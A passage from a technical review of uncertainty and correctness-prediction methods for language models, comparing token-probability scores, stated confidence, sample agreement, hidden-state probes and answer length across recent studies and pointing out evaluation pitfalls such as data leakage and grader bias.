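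Summing token log-probabilities penalises long answers because every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99 has a sequence probability of 0.13, so it can score far below a one-word guess. This length penalty can distort an evaluation if the grader is also sensitive to length.

Averaging has the opposite fault, because many easy tokens can outweigh one doubtful token. If an answer has nineteen tokens at probability 0.99 and the city at 0.5, its perplexity is 1.05, where 1 would mean complete certainty. The answer-token probability avoids both faults, but only if a program can find the token that matters. This is easy when the answer is an option letter, but it becomes hard when the answer is a paragraph in which several words could be wrong.

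Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats whichever one the model picks, but the probability of the written token is nine times higher if it picks the first.

Some of these scores are the same baseline under different names. Sequence probability and its logarithm rank answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. The same is true of perplexity and the average log-probability per token.

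A correct answer can also have a low sequence probability because it can be worded in several ways. For example, the model might split its probability between "The capital is Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is a score meant to remove this effect. At each step, it uses an entailment model to find which of the most likely alternative tokens keep the meaning and which contradict it. It then divides the probability of the tokens that keep the meaning by the total probability of both groups.

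*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) tested claim-conditioned probability (CCP) on 2,499 factual claims from biographies that Mistral 7B wrote and GPT-4 graded. CCP had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the probability of the claim's own tokens.

### Asking the model

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in 2022. The model answers the question. It is then given the question and the answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of the token "True". The yes-or-no query that Xiao and colleagues used as an untrained baseline works the same way. Without access to token probabilities, one can repeat the true-or-false question several times and count how often the reply is "True".

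Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) beat sequence probability on various tasks for large models. Vashurin and colleagues tested it on two models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, and found it no better than random in most cases. They suggested that the models were too small. Neither model had instruction tuning (further training on following requests), so difficulty with the question format may also have contributed.

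Stated confidence is simpler. The model reports how sure it is in words or as a number, and a program reads the score from the text. Katherine Tian and colleagues compared several ways of asking in 2023. Vashurin and colleagues tested six prompts of this kind and measured the ranking with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one rejects answers in order, starting with the least confident, and plots the average quality of those that remain. If A is the area under this curve, then

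PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Rejecting at random gives 0, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a negative value is worse than random. The results for GPT-4o-mini, with agreement among samples for comparison, were:

| How the model reports its confidence | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words, with the answer | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| As a number, with the answer | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
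| As a number, with several guesses | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| As a number, in a second turn | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| As a number, in a second turn, with several guesses | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| As a number, in a second turn, after reasoning | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

On TriviaQA, changing the prompt could more than double the PRR. No prompt was best on all three datasets, and the ranking of prompts differed between models. Asking for confidence in words did worst on every dataset for GPT-4o-mini, but for Mistral 7B Instruct it beat four of the five numerical prompts on CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text. If a paper reports stated confidence from only one prompt, that prompt may therefore be a weak one. Averaging the stated confidence over several samples is another option, but it requires extra responses.

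The prompt changes the model's answers as well as the confidence scores. The chat version of Stable LM 2 12B got between 43% and 56% of MMLU questions right, depending on how the prompt asked for confidence. Two predictors that use different prompts may therefore be scoring different answers. A gap in PRR or AUROC then depends on both how good the scores are and how hard it is to tell correct from incorrect answers in each set.

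### Simple scores against elaborate ones

The main comparison by Vashurin and colleagues covers 28 scores on two base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B. The table gives PRR for some of these scores on question answering. The first four use a single response, though P(True) also requires a follow-up question and CCP requires an entailment model. The last three need several samples. Pairwise similarity measures how much the sampled answers entail each other on average, and SAR weights tokens and samples by their relevance to the meaning.

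| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean, Stable LM | Mean, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| P(True) | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| CCP | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
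| Pairwise similarity | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The four dataset columns are for Stable LM. No score had a higher mean than sequence probability (the product of the token probabilities) on either model, although CCP and SAR tied with it. Semantic entropy, which takes several times the computation, had a mean 0.08 lower on Stable LM and 0.05 lower on Mistral. Vashurin and colleagues note that many studies omit sequence probability and compare their methods with entropy-based scores, which often do worse. A method that outperforms semantic entropy may therefore not outperform sequence probability.

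This advantage is limited to short answers. For outputs of one or two characters, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 and pairwise similarity had 0.64. For outputs of more than 210 characters, sequence probability fell to 0.26, while pairwise similarity was 0.63. The short outputs are mostly letter answers to exam questions, and the long ones include summaries and worked solutions, so the trend reflects the type of task as well as length.

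In translation, which method did better depended on the metric used to score quality. On French-to-English translations by Mistral, mean token entropy had a PRR of 0.42 and pairwise similarity had 0.22 when quality was scored with COMET, a translation metric. With AlignScore, a model that checks whether one text supports another, mean token entropy fell to 0.14 and pairwise similarity stayed at 0.22. Pairwise similarity also relies on a model that judges whether texts support each other, which may explain why it did relatively better with AlignScore.

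Combining token probabilities with comparisons between sampled answers doesn't always help. CoCoA multiplies an answer's uncertainty under the token probabilities by its average dissimilarity to other samples. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' test, CoCoA was better calibrated than sequence probability but had a lower AUROC.

In a June 2026 preprint, Ou and colleagues tested 16 methods on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and on DeepSeek-V3. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, with no reasoning before the answer, the AUROC was 0.710 for perplexity and 0.676 for sequence probability. P(True) and SelfCheckGPT, which needs additional samples, both scored 0.650, and stated confidence scored 0.577. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, perplexity again scored higher than SelfCheckGPT, at 0.638 against 0.513, with an uncertainty of about 0.04 on each figure.

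In the overall ranking for the small models, two scores based on similarity among samples took the top two places, and sequence probability was the best single-response method. The ranking averages seven metrics, and the calibration metrics among them help sequence probability on weak models. With Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, sequence probability had a worse AUROC than perplexity but a much better ECE (0.52 against 0.74). The model got most of those questions wrong, so sequence probability, which is low for every answer, was closer to its accuracy.

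The self-assessment methods in this study seem to have scored different answers from the other methods. On GSM8K, the average error rate among retained answers was 98% for sequence probability and 87% for P(True), although P(True) had the lower AUROC (0.375 against 0.473). Only about 2% of the answers scored by sequence probability were right, so even a perfect ranking could not have lowered their error rate to 87%. The study's P(True) and perplexity figures for this dataset are therefore not directly comparable.

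### Hedging words and long answers

The 80-model study by Tao and colleagues compares three scores that need only one response: the inverse of perplexity, a confidence number stated by the model, and hedging language. For the hedging score, the model answers in ordinary prose, and a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, judges how much uncertainty the answer conveys through words such as "probably" and "might". On MMLU-Pro, hedging language had better AUROC and calibration than the other two scores.

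However, the token-probability baseline was a weak version. It used perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a response, including the reasoning and the statement of confidence as well as the answer. On a multiple-choice exam, the probability of the option letter would have been a fairer baseline. The judge's ratings also depended on more than hedging. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge tended to rate those responses as uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, and Tao and colleagues point out that this raised the AUROC of hedging language for small models even though they didn't express uncertainty any better.

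That study did not include agreement, because measuring it requires several generations. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, does include it. The preprint covers 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using science and arithmetic questions from seven datasets. The responses are long because the models reason in writing, but each ends in an answer that a program can check. Agreement gave the most reliable calibration. Stated confidence was systematically biased and had little correlation with correctness.

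This differs from the result for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, where five of the six prompts for stated confidence beat agreement. The two results may not conflict, because Müller and colleagues studied calibration, while PRR measures only ranking. The studies also used different models, and the GPT-4o-mini answers were mostly short. Neither result justifies leaving out either comparator.

Müller and colleagues also examined the probabilities of option letters before and after instruction tuning. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had found that the base model was well calibrated and the tuned model much less so. In the newer study, instruction tuning led models to put nearly all of the probability on one letter, which the preprint calls polarization. If almost every answer has a probability near 1, the probabilities give little information about which answers are wrong.

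Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about tuning. In the Qwen3 family, tuned models had better AUROC and calibration than base models on all three scores. The results may differ because one group used the probability of a single letter and the other used an average over a whole response.

The score for a single letter can be its raw probability or its probability after rescaling the letters to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to A, 0.20 to the other three letters together and 0.50 to tokens that are not letters. The raw probability of A is 0.30, and the rescaled probability is 0.60. The rescaled score measures how likely A is relative to the other options, but ignores the 0.50 probability that the model would write something other than a letter. A paper should report which version it used.

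### Choosing between answers to one question

Sequence probability can separate questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong but be of little use for choosing among several answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested both uses in *When are likely answers right?*, with Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, six benchmarks and eight ways of generating text. Within a dataset, answers with a higher log-probability were usually right more often. This relationship was generally stronger where a model was more accurate. It was strongest on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and negative for base models on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

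These correlations are easy to overestimate because Zenn and Geiping sort the answers into ten bins and correlate the averages. Suppose the bins are equal in size and evenly spaced in log-probability, and accuracy rises in equal steps from 45% in the lowest bin to 55% in the highest. The binned correlation is then 1, but the AUROC is only about 0.54.

Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relation between log-probability and correctness among repeated responses to the same prompt. The correlations were often weak or scattered evenly around zero. Changing the settings of a generation method to produce more probable text did not reliably raise accuracy either.

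Althoubi found much the same when using confidence to weight votes. The study compared seven weighting methods with a plain majority vote among eight samples, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the cases where they differed. Sequence probability is therefore a weak baseline for choosing among samples, and new methods for doing so should be compared with a majority vote instead.

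### Reasoning models

Long reasoning makes both sums and averages harder to use. With reasoning on, Althoubi's Qwen3 models produce about 6,300 tokens per response on average. In a response of that length, one token with a probability of 0.5 changes the per-token average by about 0.0001, while a sum depends largely on length. A researcher can instead score only the final answer, but the reasoning has usually determined that answer by then.

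Althoubi fitted a linear combination of six predictors to each model, including the log-probability of the answer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on. Overall, the weight was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of the four others.

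The weights alone don't establish Althoubi's conclusion that, for the 8B model with reasoning on, a more confident answer token predicts a wrong answer. Each weight describes the effect of one predictor while the other five, including agreement, stay fixed. The log-probability could still be higher for right answers overall and take a negative weight because agreement already accounts for its positive association with correctness. Measuring the log-probability's AUROC by itself, with reasoning on and off, would test the conclusion directly. The safer conclusion is that a formula fitted with reasoning off may not carry over to the same model with reasoning on.

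Althoubi suggests that the chain of thought commits the model to an answer before it writes the answer token, so the token's probability reflects how firm that commitment is. A result from Bahuguna's study, which Althoubi cites, fits this explanation. Samples that disagreed with the majority had a median margin of 20.52 nats, just as large as the margin for samples that agreed. That makes one token about 800 million times as likely as another.

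The entropy of the answer tokens was no more stable. For a single model, its AUROC ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks. The entropy of the eight sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model. A paper that lists "entropy" as a baseline therefore needs to specify whether it was computed over tokens or sampled answers.

Reasoning doesn't weaken every single-response score. Tao and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better calibrated than other models and had a slightly better AUROC. Müller and colleagues found polarized letter probabilities in reasoning models too, although reasoning seemed to reduce the polarization in some providers' models.

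### Stated confidence and commitment

If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict correctness at least about as well as it predicts what the model does next. Kumaran (2026), of Google DeepMind, tests this in two phases in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first phase, a model answers a question and reports its confidence without being told about the second. In the second phase, the model sees its answer again and decides whether to give that answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

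The experiment tested four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability of the option letter predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence reached 0.53 to 0.65 when the model chose from ten labelled levels and 0.51 to 0.68 when it gave a number. In one case the number was useless because Gemma 4 answered 100 on more than 98% of the questions.

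Stated confidence predicted the later decision much better than it predicted correctness. On the labelled scale, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the decision than for correctness, with a median difference of 0.13. For letter probability, the median difference was 0.018.

Such a gap could arise even if the model's confidence contained only information about correctness. If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off, its confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence shared with letter probability. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness only slightly better than chance. This argument depends on letter probability being a good measure of the model's evidence for its answer, which is more plausible when the model answers without reasoning.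 Kumaran also reports a similar gap in four reasoning models on four benchmarks.

In a regression that predicted correctness from all three scores, letter probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation, while each stated score added very little (a median of 2%). If a new predictor beats only stated confidence on multiple-choice questions with non-reasoning models, we therefore still don't know whether it beats letter probability, which requires no extra work to obtain when token probabilities are available.

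### Where token probabilities are available

Open-weight models give access to all of these scores, but access varies among commercial models. Kumaran could compute letter probabilities for GPT-4o, but notes that many widely deployed models don't expose their internal probabilities. Access can differ between models from the same company, so anyone planning a comparison has to check the documentation for the exact model and service.

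If a service returns only the probability of each generated token, one can still compute sequence log-probability, perplexity and answer-token probability. Exact token entropy requires the whole distribution, so a list of the few most likely alternatives gives only an approximation. If the service hides a reasoning model's chain of thought, only the visible answer can be scored.

Stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers both need only the model's text, although Kumaran calls stated confidence the only measure available for many deployed models. Agreement has the better record on long answers. A study of a model that returns only text should report both measures, and can test its method against token probabilities on an open-weight model.

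## Probes trained on hidden states

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers before computing token probabilities. Each layer produces a hidden state, a list of up to several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts whether the answer is right. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces the hidden states anyway.

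### Building a probe

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to a set of questions and have a grader label each one right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0).
2. Choose a token position, such as the last token of the prompt or of the answer.
3. Run the text through the model and save the hidden state h at that position for every candidate layer.
4. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets, with all answers to one question in the same set.
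5. For each layer, fit a logistic regression on the training set.
6. Keep the layer with the highest AUROC on the validation set, and score the test set once.

The regression gives each answer the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. Fitting finds the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises confident mistakes on the training answers. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and its strength λ is also chosen using the validation set.

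Without regularisation, a probe easily memorises its training set. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses hidden states of 2,560 numbers and only 444 programming tasks. When each hidden state has more numbers than there are training examples, some choice of weights will almost always separate the right training answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only the score on unseen tasks is therefore informative. The probe's average AUROC on those tasks was 0.881 over 50 random splits, compared with 0.657 for prompt length.

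That probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so it gives every attempt at a task the same score and may mostly reflect the task's difficulty. A probe at a later position can also use the answer. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) has a model judge a finished program and trains two probes on the hidden state at the last token of the judging prompt. The probes have the same input but different labels, so one predicts whether the program is correct and the other predicts whether the model's verdict is correct.

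The data also needs careful preparation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses probes for a different purpose, standardizes each number in the hidden state using its mean and standard deviation in the training set only. It also balances the two classes in the training set by discarding examples of the more common one, but keeps the natural proportions in the test set.

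A small neural network can detect patterns that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can't. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compared the two and found little or no gain from the network under standard decoding. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, where the network predicted whether a majority vote among five samples would succeed with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.64 for the linear probe. When the target was the success rate, the network's results at high reasoning deteriorated more than the linear probe's. A linear probe is therefore a sensible default, and a network is worth adding for reasoning models.

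### Errors that inflate the result

The most serious mistake is to put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from the small open model Gemma 3 4B. On 84.6% of the questions, the ten answers were all right or all wrong. A probe trained on some answers to a question could therefore predict whether the others were correct almost perfectly, just by identifying the question.

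*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that this error inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. A second error involved a scorer that compared two candidate answers. In testing, the better candidate always came first, and the scorer had learned to prefer whichever came first. The newer paper splits the data by question and scores each pair in both orders. It also resamples whole questions when computing confidence intervals, because answers to the same question aren't independent.

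Different questions can also leak information if they share material. The financial benchmark in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) has 1,138 questions about 278 documents, and splitting by question instead of by document raised AUROC by up to 0.03. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes the same problem when several questions are about one scientist. The effect was negligible in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for corrupted reasoning. Keeping all variants of a problem together when splitting the data changed AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models.

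Leakage between training and test sets can lower a probe's score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test example the training example's label, which was wrong. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, compared with 0.56 when pairs stayed together, so validation scores from a split that separates pairs are useless for choosing a layer.

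Choosing the layer on the test set tends to inflate the probe's score, because a layer can come out best by chance. Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set contains 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 0.86 on average. The actual bias is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and all the layers share one test set, but it still favours the probe.

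A grader's bias is hard to notice when it affects both the training and test labels. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the grader marked some yes-or-no answers wrong because the model had written "true" or "false" instead of "yes" or "no". A probe trained on those labels can learn that "true" tends to be marked wrong, which raises its test score without making it better at detecting errors.

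Even without these mistakes, 0.5 is too low a reference point. *Confidently Wrong* trained a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B, which had no training on language or finance. The probe's AUROC was 0.625 because even random layers preserve surface features of the text. This pilot split the data by question, so documents shared between the training and test sets may also have contributed. A probe on the real model's input layer, which represents each token without its context, reached about 0.62 to 0.67. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was about 0.5, as expected.

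A classifier that uses only the words of the prompt is a similar check. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. A classifier based on weighted word counts did as well as the probe on most of their tests with factual questions.

### When a comparison needs a probe

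A new method that reads internal states or learns from labelled answers should be compared with a linear probe, because agreement and token probabilities use neither internal states nor labels. If the model returns only text, a text classifier trained on the labels can replace the probe.

Cacioli's April 2026 preprint, a single-author study of one model, shows how much this can matter. Cacioli measured several scores on 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions and fitted six probes on the other 2,000. The probes were regularised logistic regressions, one for each combination of three layers and two token positions. The table includes three of them.

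| Score | AUROC | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 | Text |
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.701 | Token probabilities |
| Probe, first layer, last answer token | 0.619 | Hidden states and labels |
| Probe, last layer, last answer token | 0.805 | Hidden states and labels |
| Probe, middle layer, last answer token | 0.837 | Hidden states and labels |
| "Self-consistency" over ten samples | 0.999 | The answer key |

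Stated confidence was nearly useless because the model gave the maximum value on 97.7% of questions. The main probe configuration used the last layer, so the figure to compare with other methods is 0.805 rather than 0.837, which is the best of six results on the test questions.

Cacioli explains the 0.999 by the number of correct samples among the ten, which is a pass rate, not a measure of agreement. It shows that if this model gets a question right ten times out of ten, it will almost certainly get it right again. The study gives no AUROC for agreement.

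Cacioli mainly aimed to train the model to state better confidence numbers, using the pass rate as the target. The preregistered attempt failed and lowered AUROC to 0.509, because a filter had removed nearly all the low targets from the training set. An exploratory second attempt without the filter reached 0.774. The paper compares this with the entropy score and reports a loss of about 22.5% relative to the pass rate's AUROC of 0.999. Measured from chance (0.5), however, the trained confidence keeps only 55% of the pass rate's advantage.

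Entropy is also the wrong comparison because it uses no labels. The main probe was fitted on the same 2,000 questions, with one graded answer per question instead of ten, and scored 0.031 higher than the trained confidence. The comparison isn't exact, because the confidence training changed the model's answers and lowered its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. The trained confidence can still be useful where users see only text, but it provided no more information about correctness than a simple probe.

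### From short answers to long text

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", on the hidden state of the prompt. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, which compared classifiers trained on several layers to see which best separated true statements from false ones. In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced probes that predict semantic entropy from hidden states. These probes need no correctness labels and, once trained, no repeated sampling, but they were less accurate than semantic entropy computed from real samples. Hadas Orgad and colleagues then found that information about errors is concentrated in a few tokens, so the choice of token position matters.

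Earlier probe studies mostly used short answers, each with a single claim to grade. More recent studies apply probes to long texts that mix true and false claims. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in a model's text and label each one as supported or not. They trained a linear probe to score every token and used the highest token score within each item as that item's score. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights.

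The table gives the AUROC of both probes and of the best of three untrained scores (perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy). LongFact and HealthBench have long answers. The probes were not trained on any data from HealthBench or MATH.

| Test set | Llama model | Best untrained score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.760 (perplexity) | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.714 (semantic entropy) | 0.867 | 0.905 |
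| HealthBench | 8B | 0.665 (token entropy) | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.647 (token entropy) | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.938 (token entropy) | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.842 (token entropy) | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.852 (semantic entropy) | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.793 (semantic entropy) | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long text, the linear probe led by 0.09 to 0.23. Its lead was smaller on short answers and mathematics, and with the 8B model it lost to token entropy on TriviaQA and narrowly to semantic entropy on MATH. Part of the probes' advantage comes from training on about 25,000 annotated responses, since the untrained scores used no labels.

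Much of what these probes detect seems to be in the text itself. When one model's LoRA probe was applied to another model's text, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. In that case the probe can't be relying mainly on uncertainty internal to the model that wrote the text, so a text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a useful baseline.

The labels have errors too. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling method on Wikipedia passages with planted mistakes. It caught 80.6% of the mistakes but flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If it made random errors at those rates on the test data, a perfect detector of false items would have an AUROC of at most about 0.82 against its labels. The probes scored higher than that on long text, so either the labels are more accurate on real model output or the probes have learned some of the method's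 systematic errors. A larger set of human labels would help to settle this, since the human check covered only 50 items and matched the method's labels on 84% of them.

Even if the results are accurate, they aren't good enough for many uses. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the best probe found 72% of the unsupported items on LongFact. When the group used probes to withhold answers to short factual questions, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

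*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports further gains on similar data from a small neural network. On TriviaQA, for example, the network scores 0.922 and a linear probe scores 0.834. But the paper's AUROC and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places in every row, although the two measures should differ. Its perplexity baseline also scores 0.30 on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, far below chance, whereas Obeso and colleagues measured 0.90 for answers from that model. These results are therefore weak evidence that the network is better than a linear probe.

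### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models produce thousands of hidden states per answer, which makes it harder to choose a probe's input. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared more than ten methods on 347,496 responses from six open-weight models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained each method on ten datasets and tested it on six others, covering mathematics, medicine, finance, law and general reasoning. Several methods divide the response into chunks and use one hidden state per chunk.

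| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Probe on single chunks | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Token-probability statistics per chunk | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Convolution over all chunk states | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Best graph network over chunk states | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Text classifier on the whole response | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text classifier with chunk structure | 0.670 | 0.148 |

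The single-chunk probe is a small neural network that reads the chunks in order and stops at the first one whose score passes a threshold. Using all the chunks raised AUROC by about 0.05, but more elaborate networks added almost nothing. The text classifier had the highest AUROC without using hidden states. Its lead over the graph network was only 0.013, and each method's results had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 across models, so the order of the top few methods is uncertain.

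All of these AUROCs are much lower than the 0.8 or more that probes reach in other studies. One reason is that the predictors were tested only on datasets they were not trained on. Another is that Khanmohammadi and colleagues computed AUROC within each dataset and then averaged, so telling easy datasets from hard ones did not raise a predictor's score.

The benchmark also limited responses to 4,096 tokens. This probably cut off many solutions, since Qwen3-8B, one of its six models, averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 with reasoning on in Althoubi's study. A text classifier could raise its AUROC by learning to detect unfinished responses, without assessing the reasoning.

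The benchmark leaves out agreement, the baseline that counts matching answers, because sampling several long responses takes too much compute. Its results therefore don't show whether any of these trained methods beats that baseline.

### Probes on new datasets

Althoubi fitted predictors on MATH-500 and tested them on the study's other four benchmarks. The table shows how AUROC changed from MATH-500 to those four together.

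| Model | Probe | Agreement | Sequence log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | −0.039 | −0.122 | +0.141 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | −0.042 | −0.113 | +0.146 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | +0.084 | −0.100 | 0.000 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | +0.152 | +0.007 | +0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | −0.053 | −0.114 | −0.013 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | −0.069 | −0.094 | +0.010 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.161 | −0.132 | +0.076 |
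| Gemma-3-27B | −0.211 | −0.167 | +0.101 |

The probe got worse in six of the eight models, by 0.039 to 0.211. Failure to transfer does not explain the whole drop, because agreement, which involves no training, lost 0.10 on average, compared with 0.04 for the probe. The new benchmarks must therefore be harder for some predictors regardless of training. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice exams are one likely cause.

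The probe's small average drop in AUROC doesn't prove that it transfers well either, because a probe that starts near chance has little room to drop. The study reports only the changes, not the AUROCs themselves. It calls the probe a "last-token probe" but doesn't specify the layer or the fitting procedure.

A comparison on one dataset can still give the wrong winner. For Gemma-3-27B, the probe's score fell by 0.211 from MATH-500 to the other benchmarks, while sequence log-probability's rose by 0.101. A probe that led log-probability by less than 0.312 on MATH-500 would therefore have trailed it on the other benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, that threshold is 0.180. The shift went the other way for the two Olmo models, so a fixed correction would not work for every model.

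Transfer also depends on how much the new data differ from the training data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently across domains. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long texts came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on short answers, while probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long texts. Cacioli's trained confidence fell from 0.774 on TriviaQA to 0.616 on MMLU.

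Applying a predictor to a model it wasn't fitted on can damage its calibration more than its ranking. Althoubi's combination of six predictors, fitted on Gemma-3 models and applied to Olmo-3, had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.870 when fitted on Olmo-3. Its ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.343.

A fair test of a new trained method trains it and the probe on the same dataset, then scores both on unseen questions from that dataset and on at least one other dataset. Both evaluations should also include agreement and sequence log-probability, because a trained method that beats them only on questions from the training dataset may have learned little more than patterns specific to that dataset.

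## Answer length and biased grading

Answer length is the simplest baseline to compute. A program counts the words or tokens and gives shorter answers a higher score, without extra samples, token probabilities or labels. This often works because wrong answers tend to be longer. It can also seem to work because the grader marks long answers wrong even when they are correct.

*U-Space* (2026) compares the lengths of right and wrong reasoning traces, pooled over three models. Across its four benchmarks, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right trace, but the two distributions overlapped a lot.

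A model may write more on questions that are hard for it. Longer texts are also more likely to be marked wrong when a single error fails the whole text. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, a text with ten claims is wrong 65% of the time.

Length can also be a proxy for the type of request. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six vision-language models on 856 chest X-rays. Response length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of up to 0.908. Each model received three requests per image: describe the findings, answer a yes-or-no question, and give a differential diagnosis. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no answers averaged 187 characters, and 20.8% contained errors. Its descriptions and diagnoses averaged 1,229 and 1,834 characters, with errors in 95.7% and 97.2%. Given these rates, predicting errors from the type of request alone would give an AUROC of about 0.91 for this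 model. Length may therefore add little once the type of request is known.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better with longer reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.5's average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.50 in the quarter of cases with the shortest traces and 0.58 in the quarter with the longest. The correlation with trace length was significant for only two models, and it was below 0.2 for both. Since longer isn't always worse, a fair test of length has to set whether longer answers count as more or less likely to be correct before anyone looks at the test labels.

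### How a grader can create a length effect

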